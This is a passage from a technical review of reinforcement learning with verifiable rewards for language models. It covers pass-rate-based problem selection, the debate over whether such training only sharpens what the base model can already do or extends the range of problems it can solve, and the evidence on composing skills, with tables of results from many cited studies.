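The most direct method is to measure pass rates just before each update. For LILO, Foster and colleagues usually drew four times as many problems as they needed, sampled eight attempts at each, and trained on the quarter with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Bae and colleagues kept drawing problems until they filled a batch with pass rates in a chosen band. Both methods keep up with the model as it changes but, like dynamic sampling, spend compute on attempts at problems they then reject.

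Predicting a problem's pass rate avoids the extra computation needed to measure it. MoPPS, the method Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, keeps a tally of successes and failures for each problem, and in some runs gives older results less weight. It draws a random pass rate for each candidate from the range that is plausible given its tally, then trains on the problems whose draws are closest to 50%. These random draws, a technique called Thompson sampling, give rarely tried problems a chance of selection.

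Kong, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the Rasch curve in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their method, competence-difficulty alignment sampling (CDAS), applies the curve to the model's competence minus the problem's difficulty to predict a pass rate. A problem's difficulty is the average amount by which the model has fallen short of these predictions, and the model's competence is the negative of the average difficulty of all problems. Half of each batch comes from problems whose difficulty is just above the model's competence, and half from problems just below it.

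These numbers are not true Rasch difficulties, because an average shortfall must lie between -1 and 1, which compresses the scale. With a competence of 0, for example, a problem that the model always solves would settle at a predicted pass rate of only 60%. The numbers still rank the problems, and the method mainly needs a ranking.

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, noted that a short training run never reaches most of the problems in a large collection, so a separate tally for each problem has little data behind it. Koyluoglu instead sorted 37,970 competition-style problems into nine bins, according to how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training, the method tracks how mixed the marks from each bin currently are and uses Thompson sampling to choose among the bins.

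The table compares scores after training, in percent. Each experiment used its own tests, so scores are comparable only within a row. Dynamic sampling accepts any group with both correct and incorrect answers, however uneven the split.

| Experiment | Model | No selection | Medium problems preferred | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues, PPO on MATH | Rho-1B | 19.1 | 21.8 | not tested |
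| Foster and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.5 | 37.1 | not tested |
| Bae and colleagues, 30–70% band | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.3 | 30.1 | 27.3 |
| Bae and colleagues, 30–70% band | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 41.8 | 39.9 |
| Qu and colleagues, MATH | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Qu and colleagues, MATH | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.3 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Kong and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
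| Koyluoglu, 8 problems × 8 attempts | Qwen3-1.7B | 40.2 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| Li and colleagues, fixed medium band | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.4 | 64.5 | not tested |

### Faster training or a better final model

Preferring problems of medium difficulty beat no selection in every row, usually by two to four points. The comparison with dynamic sampling is less clear. Bae and colleagues got most of their improvement by narrowing the difficulty band, and little from removing uniform groups alone. In the other three experiments that included dynamic sampling, preferring medium problems gave almost the same score as training on any mixed group, but took less compute.

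That advantage can be large. Qu and colleagues matched dynamic sampling on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 737,000 attempts instead of 2.9 million. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, dynamic sampling took 2.33 times as long as CDAS. The two methods also scored about the same on programming problems, 18.3% for dynamic sampling and 18.2% for CDAS, compared with 15.2% for random choice.

The five-test averages of Bae and colleagues also support training on a band that excludes both the easiest and the hardest problems. With only easy or only hard problems removed, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 23.8% to 25.9%, below the 26.3% of plain GRPO. Choosing the problems once, from the starting model's pass rates, only matched plain GRPO at 26.3%. Small differences between their bands mean little, though, because one of the five tests was an AIME set on which a single extra right answer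 appears to have raised the average by about 0.7 points.

Qu and colleagues tested target success rates of 30%, 50% and 70% on the Countdown number puzzle with Qwen2.5-3B, and 50% worked best. The result doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the predictions were also less accurate at the other two targets. Aiming for 70% filled batches with problems that the model always solved, and aiming for 30% brought in too many that it always failed. A middle target leaves the most room for error in both directions, which may explain much of its advantage.

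It is harder to establish whether a model trained without selection would eventually catch up. With selection, Foster and colleagues matched plain PPO's best score on MATH in 2.5 times fewer updates. Each update took 280 seconds instead of 220, so reaching that score took about half the time. On GSM8K, the runs with and without selection both leveled off, with selection ending 2.1 points higher. Kong and colleagues reached 44.5% after 55 updates, already above the 44.1% that random choice reached after 110, but they stopped there. In Qu and colleagues' MATH experiments, performance collapsed during training without selection, so part of their three-point gap reflects a difference in stability.

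Koyluoglu made the most careful comparison, with 168 short runs. The runs covered ten ways of dividing attempts among problems, with at least three learning rates per method for each division, and two random seeds. Tuning the learning rate matters because selecting problems changes the size of the updates. With eight problems and eight attempts at each, the best learning rate for the curriculum was eight times the best one for random selection. Using the same rate for both can therefore bias the comparison in either direction.

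Accuracy rose from 37.5% before training to, at best, 42.9% with the curriculum and 41.6% with random choice. Random choice stopped improving at 16,000 attempts, while the curriculum was still improving at 32,000, the largest budget in the main comparison. Koyluoglu then extended two of the setups from 250 to 1,000 updates, and the curriculum stayed ahead by 1.3 points in one and 1.1 in the other. This is good evidence that selecting problems can raise final accuracy, at least for a small model. The curriculum was slower early in training, taking 8,000 attempts to reach 40% accuracy, compared with 4,000 for random choice.

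The gain came from solving the same problems more consistently rather than solving a wider range of problems. Averaged over the ten setups, the curriculum raised the share of test problems the model got right in all 16 attempts from 14.2% to 15.1%. The share it solved at least once was 75.0%, compared with 75.5% for random choice, a difference within the noise.

Koyluoglu also found that removing uniform groups does not by itself explain the benefit. Across the ten setups, the share of uniform groups that the curriculum removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. With 4 problems per update and 32 attempts at each, the curriculum removed 96% of uniform groups and gained 0.9 points. With 32 problems and 4 attempts at each, it removed 57% and gained 2.1 points. With 4 problems and 4 attempts at each, it removed 55% and lost 1.4 points.

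The variety of difficulties within an update predicted the gain much better, with a correlation of 0.88. But when Koyluoglu deliberately increased the variety, accuracy rose much less than this correlation would predict, so variety may only accompany whatever causes the gain. Concentrating on medium problems seems risky when each update contains only a few problems, because the curriculum did worse than random choice in three of the four setups that used four problems per update.

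### Moving on from the middle

If the 50% rule were enough to choose problems, the best curriculum would keep finding new problems of medium difficulty as the model improved. Li and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which attempted each problem eight times. One curriculum always used problems the model got right three to five times. A staged curriculum started with problems it got right five to seven times and moved to harder bands when progress on a separate set of problems stalled.

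| Training method | GSM8K accuracy, average of three seeds |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Always 3–5 right out of 8 | 64.5% |
| Easy-to-hard order, set before training | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to 2–4 right out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates at 1–3 right out of 8 | 64.1% |

Keeping to medium-difficulty problems was no better than plain GRPO. Moving to moderately hard problems added 1.4 points, but the next step erased the gain. This pattern held for all three seeds. The comparison somewhat favors the first three methods, because the researchers reported each method's best test score from any point in training but chose the 65.9% checkpoints without looking at the test set.

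The staged model trained on easier problems before it trained on those it got right two to four times out of eight, so the experiment doesn't show that this band is the best one. The order may matter more than the exact band. A fixed easy-to-hard order, based on pass rates measured before training and never updated, gave about half of the staged method's advantage over the fixed medium band.

The failure of the fixed medium band seems to conflict with the gains that Bae and colleagues got from a similar band. Batch size may explain the difference. Bae's team filled each update with 16 problems, whereas plain GRPO in the GSM8K experiment used one problem per update. That is even fewer than the four per update with which Koyluoglu usually saw selection backfire.

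The drop in the hardest band fits the theory less well. Every group in that band is mixed, so GRPO had a reward signal throughout. Perhaps more of the successes at low pass rates were correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, as happened with STaR at higher temperatures. Li and colleagues did not check the reasoning, so their results do not establish the cause.

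## The view that the loop only sharpens what the base model can already do

Researchers use "sharpening" to mean training that makes a model more consistent without widening the range of problems it can solve, as Koyluoglu's curriculum did. Yue and colleagues argue that RLVR in general does this, and that the base model could have written even the trained model's correct solutions.

The argument starts with how a model explores. Programs that play Go can begin with random moves and keep improving, because even a random game produces a winner. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and a random string of tokens practically never solves a mathematics problem. The model succeeds often enough to be rewarded only because of habits it acquired in pretraining. Those habits also limit its search, since attempts that stray far from them are mostly nonsense and receive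 no reward.

The view also predicts that the loop will make the model worse at some problems. Making the sampled correct solutions more likely makes all other outputs less likely, and *AGPO* (2026) points out that these include correct solutions the model has not sampled yet. Average accuracy can therefore rise even as the model becomes unable to solve some problems that the base model solved occasionally.

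Yue and colleagues don't conclude that RLVR is useless. A model that solves a problem on the first try takes far less compute to use than one that needs a hundred tries. When they answered questions about the work, they also declined to claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and left open whether larger models and more data would change the result.

### The crossover test

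A higher pass@1 doesn't show whether training added new successes or only made old ones more frequent, because either would raise it. The crossover test compares pass@k for the base and trained models as k grows.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. Training raises the pass rate to 90% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 on average and the base model 2. But the trained model can never solve more than 60, and the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 99. If training had instead taught the model to solve problems that the base model never solves, the base model's total would level off below the trained model's.

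The test has two weaknesses. It compares totals, so a model that gained 10 problems and lost 20 would look the same as one that gained none and lost 10. It also means little when k is very large, because pass rates are almost never exactly zero and both curves approach 100% with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues accept the second point but argue that the size of the probability matters, because reinforcement learning might find a solution that the base model writes once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts but is unlikely to find one it writes once in 10 billion. They ran the test with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

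### Base models that catch up

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, against versions that other developers had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They used six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the AIME. The trained models led on every benchmark with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models known for strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points above their base models but also fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

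The pattern was the same for programming and visual reasoning. The starting models for those tasks had already been instruction-tuned, so "base" there means the model just before RLVR.

Yue's team also ran its own training on 2,000 competition problems and held out 821 more for testing. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B over the course of one GRPO run.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
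|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the drop in pass@256 came after most of the gain in pass@1. The first 150 updates raised pass@1 on the test problems by nearly 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In a shorter comparison of six algorithms, pass@256 on the test problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, which is closer to no change than to a loss.

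The trained model's less random output does not fully explain why it looks narrower than the base model. When Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k curve improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k.

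### Where the trained model's answers come from

Lists of solved problems show whether the trained model solved any that the base model didn't, which totals can't show. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including one it hadn't solved before. These lists are better evidence for the sharpening view than the crossing curves, though they cover few problems.

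Yue's team then measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical solutions. The team took this to mean that the base model could readily have produced the trained model's solutions.

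That inference is shaky because the test used only two AIME problems and perplexity averages over every token. If one decisive step in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of one in a million, the base model would almost never take it, but the step would raise the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

The contrast with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, is more convincing. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and it scored clearly higher than the base model at every k they plotted. The crossover test can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. The result also suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can gain abilities that RLVR did not give it.

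### Proofs that can't be guessed

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, ran the test on formal proofs written in Lean, where a computer checks every step, so a lucky final answer can't pass. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that could already write some proofs, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model was clearly better than the starting model when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when each had several hundred.

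Which solutions matter for pass@k depends on k. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more likely. For a theorem with a pass rate of one half, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 was already about 100%. For a theorem with a pass rate of 1 in 512, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Gains at large k therefore depend on making rare proofs more common.

He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the starting model, then checked which ones had become more likely after training with ordinary GRPO. Training usually raised the probability of the most probable proofs but almost never that of the rarest, a pattern they call rank bias. Nothing in GRPO's objective requires this bias, and they suspect it comes from the way the optimizer takes its steps.

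Their fix is to reward common successes less. Of the 32 attempts at a theorem, the most probable gets three quarters of the usual reward if it is correct, and the least probable gets nearly all of it. Wrong proofs still get nothing. Taking several update steps on the same batch also helped. GRPO stops raising an attempt's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, so after the common proofs reach that limit, the later steps raise the probability of the rare ones.

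During one pass through the 9,600 training theorems, the unchanged starting model proved 7,707 within 32 attempts each, a model being trained with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, and one being trained with both repairs proved 8,065. In a larger run, the repaired method raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's version of the prover, also trained with GRPO, reached 87.5%, so even without the repairs, a trained model doesn't necessarily fall behind its starting model at 128 attempts.

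These results weaken the idea that RLVR must narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They don't show that the model learned to prove theorems its predecessor never could, because a model that finds a proof once in 500 attempts can already prove the theorem. The discount may also lower pass@1. When Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tried the same discount on integration problems in *Beyond Pass@k*, pass@1 was 44%, compared with 50% for the untrained model and 60% for ordinary GRPO.

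### A loop with no teacher

Both of those studies used reinforcement learning. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) tested success-filtered self-training without a stronger model that could supply the improvement.

The tasks resemble the automatic fill feature in spreadsheets. The model sees two examples, such as a full name turned into its last initial, and must write a short program that also works on examples it has not seen. It writes the program in a small string-transformation language, and an interpreter runs it and checks the output exactly. The model was Qwen3-4B, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card. Strozzi first fine-tuned it to write such programs, which gave generator v0. Then v0 attempted new tasks, and Strozzi trained v1 on the programs that were correct. Repeating this step with v1 produced v2.

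Strozzi distinguishes amplification from compounding. A loop amplifies if its gains do not accelerate from round to round and the trained model, with its normal 8 attempts, stays below what the base model reaches with many attempts. It compounds if the gains accelerate or the trained model rises above that level.

Across four training runs, the share of easy tasks solved within 8 attempts rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, which could need longer programs than any in v0's training, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. Strozzi describes the gains as tracking the remaining room for improvement, since they faded faster on the easy tasks, where less was left to gain. This is only roughly right, because progress on the easy tasks slowed faster than the room for improvement shrank. The first round closed about a third of the gap between v0's scores at 8 and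 64 attempts, and the second closed about an eighth of what remained.

The crossover, here for one of the runs, takes v0 as the base model.

| Tasks | Generator | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | v0 | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easy | v2 | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | v0 | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard | v2 | 46.0% | 52.5% |

At 64 attempts each, v0 solved more tasks than v2 in all four runs on both sets, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200. This comparison at equal attempts matters more than the formal definition of amplification, which compares 8 attempts with 64. A loop could meet that definition even if it had learned some new tasks.

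The narrowing in what the model could solve was easy to miss during training because the training data looked more varied. The number of different correct programs the loop collected per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1.

Strozzi also trained a critic, a second version of the model that picks one of the eight candidate programs. The critic raised the share of tasks solved with a single final answer by about 9 points. The whole gain came from tasks where the candidates behaved differently on the unseen examples. A critic can only choose among programs the generator has written, so this gain is also amplification.

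The study has considerable limits. It covers one small model, one artificial language and two rounds of self-training, and 64 attempts is a modest number for measuring reach. The model trained only on successes, with no penalty for failures and no incentive to explore. Each new generator learned only from the latest round's programs. The first generator may have trained on programs that the model would never have found by itself, and later rounds could not replace them. This might explain part of the loss. Strozzi accepts that longer reinforcement learning could behave differently, and cites ProRL, a long training run whose developers report the opposite result.

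### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would hit the correct answer within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. A base model that tries many different numbers could therefore overtake a trained model by guessing answers without solving the problems.

Dragoi and colleagues found an extreme case in a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. The base model scored 100% with 8,192 attempts. They propose counting the problems that a model solves at least some fixed share of the time. On a harder version of the same problems, the base model led when the required share was below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the required share reached 2.5%. Defenders of the sharpening view can accept that result, since they agree that the base model is unreliable. The remaining dispute is whether one success in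 several hundred attempts counts as being able to solve a problem.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. To exclude guesses, they counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. Another language model judged the reasoning several times per attempt. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the crossover disappeared, and the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better test because they came out after Qwen2.5's training data was collected.

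On the other benchmarks, the advantage was small for MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model solved with sound reasoning within a few tries, and absent for Minerva. The result also depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that Wen's team checked by hand only on some of the hardest problems. If the judge accepted the trained model's reasoning more readily because it was tidier, the measured gap would be too large.

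Yue and colleagues had checked for guessing too. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved 7 of these less than 5% of the time. One of the 7 was unclear, and they found sound reasoning for 5 of the other 6. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron reported that their trained model solved four AIME problems its base model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. Yue's team then sampled that base model further. It solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120, and the team published a correct line of reasoning for each.

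Guessing is a good reason to distrust large-k scores on the AIME, but it can't explain the crossovers in Lean, where the whole proof is checked, or in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

### Larger models and later results

The early studies used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and some of their training runs lasted only a few hundred updates. At NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a much stronger model that Mistral had trained purely with RLVR, and said the conclusion held there too. But that is only one model, and it was near the frontier only in mid-2025. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@256 kept falling throughout, so there is no sign that a few hundred more updates would help, but the run doesn't show whether several thousand would.

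Crossovers still appear in newer models. *What Broke & Why* describes a run on Qwen3-14B in which 200 updates raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. But some later runs show no crossover. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%.

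Bangera and Gupta still call this sharpening. They argue that the base model's high pass@256 shows the knowledge was already there, and that the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake became no clearer during training. The first point holds for the 94.5% of problems the base model solved, but it doesn't explain the increase, which is evidence against pure sharpening by the crossover test.

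Which pattern appears may depend on how the model was trained before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports sharpening when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions. When it started directly from the pretrained model, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. The suggested reason is that a model that has already seen the solutions has little left to discover. But a crossover might have appeared at larger k, because many of Yue's base models needed more than 32 attempts to catch up, and most of those were also pretrained models with no such fine-tuning.

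*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says there is a formal proof that the base model's latent ability bounds RLVR. It cites Davis and Recht's point that these algorithms have nothing to learn from if the model never produces a correct answer. Neither this point nor Rad and colleagues' equation settles whether successes on some problems help with others.

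*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracks the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts, and reports that a fair number became solvable during standard RLVR. As training went on, these gains were increasingly offset by other problems the model could no longer solve. Pass@256 can therefore stay flat or fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems, although Yue's lists of solved problems contained only one new problem.

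## The view that practice on solvable problems moves the frontier outward

Some problems that a base model fails 256 times in a row become solvable during ordinary RLVR, even though those failures gave the model no reward signal. The model probably learns to solve them by practicing on other problems. If it learns to factor expressions reliably on easy algebra questions, it can use that skill on every question that involves factoring, including ones it has never answered correctly.

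People who hold this view accept that a model learns nothing from uniform groups, but they expect training to keep extending the set of problems it can learn from. As basic skills become reliable, some unsolved problems start to produce mixed groups, and training on those brings harder ones within range.

### How small gains multiply

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then solves the whole problem about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). If practice on other problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Making each step about 1.6 times as reliable makes a complete solution about 100 times as likely.

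If a problem has n steps and the model's reliability on each step is q, the pass rate is p = q^n. The last column of the table gives the longest problem the model would solve at least one time in eight.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Longest problem with a pass rate of at least 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.004% | 4 steps |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 9 steps |
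| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 40 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 206 steps |

At 60% per-step reliability, a model solves a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so a training run that makes 16 attempts will almost never get a signal from it. At 95%, the same problem is good training material. As reliability rises further, longer problems replace shorter ones as useful training material. At 99%, a group of attempts at a single-step problem rarely includes both successes and failures, but a 69-step problem has a pass rate of about 50%.

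Real errors aren't independent. A model can correct an earlier mistake, and one misreading can make every later step wrong. Even so, the multiplication explains how a modest improvement in basic skills could look like a new ability on long problems.

### A test with invented algebra

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this explanation with a strict definition of progress. A problem counts as unsolvable if the base model fails all 128 attempts, and as solvable after training if the pass rate reaches 12.5%, or one in eight. A single lucky answer doesn't count as progress. In the paper's example, the reliability of each step in a five-step problem rises from 30% to 70%, which lifts the pass rate for the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%.

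The researchers generated problems from four unusual algebraic systems, so that models could not rely on remembered answers. In one system, the model adds movements along a line, written in a letter code for base-7 numbers. In another, it combines the positions of three lettered rotors. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 updates, using only single-operation problems. The test problems chained two to five operations.

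After training, the models could solve 22.6% of the test problems that the base models had failed 128 times, with an average pass rate of about 60%. A model's accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps (0.69 to 0.96). Training included no chained problems, so these gains had to come from practice on single operations.

The experiment is less convincing as evidence that training extended the model's reach. A model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems by the standard that Yue and colleagues use. The researchers themselves say that RLVR amplifies the individual steps and that the new ability appears only at the level of the whole problem.

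Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, though this mostly did not happen to the Qwen models.

### When reliable steps do not combine

The formula q^n assumes that the model knows which steps to take and how to link them. If the model knows this only with probability c, the pass rate is closer to c × q^n, which is zero when c is zero, even if the model performs each step perfectly.

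Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, created almost exactly this situation. The tasks used two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Qu fine-tuned three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly, without showing them any problems that mixed the two. None of the models then solved any of 150 mixed test problems in 64 attempts each.

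After 150 GRPO updates on mixed problems, two of the three models still solved none. The third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to an average pass@1 of 48%. Qu later found that the untrained Gemma model solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes probably allowed it to start learning. Fine-tuning on 100 worked examples of mixed problems enabled the other two models to start learning too, and GRPO then raised their pass@1 to 31% and 45%.

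The fine-tuning may have made the task artificially hard, since a model trained only on single operations could learn to stop after one. But other experiments had similar results. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on separate skills raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 4.8% to 14.8%, while training on combined problems raised it to 42.6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found, using tasks about data structures, that practice on separate skills was not enough for models to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but these gains often did not carry over to problems that required both skills.

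Going from short combinations to longer ones seems easier. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. The case for a moving frontier is therefore stronger when the solvable problems already require some combining.

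### Longer training with a moving reference

Many of the runs that showed only sharpening were short. ProRL (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, trained for longer on a varied set of tasks and periodically reset the reference model used in the KL penalty. Its developers reported gains even on some tasks that the base model failed at every number of attempts they tested. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, locate these gains in two-dimensional letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks.

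NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of this kind. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the training set contained about 136,000 problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took roughly 16,000 GPU-hours over a series of runs.

Because the KL penalty can come to dominate a long run, the NVIDIA team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and restarted the optimizer, usually when validation scores fell or stopped rising. The penalty still limited sudden changes but no longer pulled the model back to where it began. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

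These gains don't show what a model can achieve from right-or-wrong marks alone. The starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. More than half of the training problems also gave graded rewards, including all the logic puzzles, where the gain was largest. For programming, the reward was the share of tests that the code passed. Since these are pass@1 gains, the evidence that new problems became solvable comes from the separate ProRL results.

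*AuXSpec* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. On a test of about 300 problems, the model after reinforcement learning solved 33 that its fine-tuned starting model had failed in 256 attempts, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. The trained model solved 88.2% of the problems within eight attempts, while the starting model solved 85.7% within 256. Yue and colleagues' lists of solved AIME problems showed the opposite pattern.

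### From zero to a complete solution

Sun and colleagues chose a task on which their base model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0% at pass@128. The task comes from DELTA, their collection of programming problems, and is based on the 2010 game Manufactoria. The model writes a program that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry, for example accepting only those whose tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue in that order. The researchers invented the programming notation and the puzzles, so the model could not have seen either before.

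Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress. The researchers then split the training into two stages:

- In the warm-up, the reward was the share of tests a program passed. A program that passed five tests out of ten now scored higher than one that passed three, so GRPO could learn from a group with no complete solutions. Progress leveled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test.
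- The researchers then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. The final model solved the whole test family.

Researchers use the term "grokking" for such a sudden jump after a long flat stretch. The flat stretch probably contained some signal. Each update used 768 attempts, so even if only one program in 10,000 was fully correct, 450 updates would have included about 35 correct programs.

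The p² growth of very low pass rates under GRPO would also produce a curve of this shape. The first doubling of the pass rate, for instance from 0.01% to 0.02%, takes half of the time before the jump and is too small to notice on a chart. Because all the puzzles in the family need much the same strategy, success on a few can quickly raise the pass rate on the rest. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they saw the same kind of jump with a 14-billion-parameter model and on other sets of problems.

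The warm-up does not always work. On a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

### Which skills carried over

The researchers studied transfer with a different task, in which the model writes a program to simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. They trained Qwen3-4B on six basic kinds of scene. The model could already solve some of these, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Performance jumped after about 200 updates, and they then tested the model on scenes it had not practiced.

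| Test scenes | Programs correct after training |
|---|---|
| Same kinds and difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| New combinations, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly | near 0% |

The new combinations are good evidence for the composition argument, because the model had almost never solved them before training and got no partial credit. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining is easier in code than in mathematics, since a program can often join two pieces of simulation without a new idea. The failure on repeating paths fits this explanation, because those scenes required a different kind of solution. The sharp decline with difficulty suggests that one round of practice moves the frontier only a limited distance.

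### Whether right-or-wrong marks are enough

The jump from 0% to 100% on Manufactoria shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it failed in 128 attempts. But this depended on giving partial credit, because the same model learned nothing when its answers were only marked right or wrong.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply two numbers of equal length, rewarding only exact answers. When they trained it on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone, accuracy passed 90% within 100 updates, but with five-digit numbers alone, accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates.

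They then mixed all lengths from three to nine digits, with no schedule for introducing them. The model began to improve on each length soon after it had improved on the one before, and it eventually made some progress even on nine-digit numbers. When the mix contained only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers, accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast between small and large gaps in length, but with longer numbers.

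Right-or-wrong marks can therefore move the frontier a long way if someone supplies suitable intermediate problems for the training set. This is easy for multiplication, because adding a digit makes a problem slightly harder without changing the method. For a hard theorem, there may be no obvious series of slightly easier problems.

### What keeps the frontier moving

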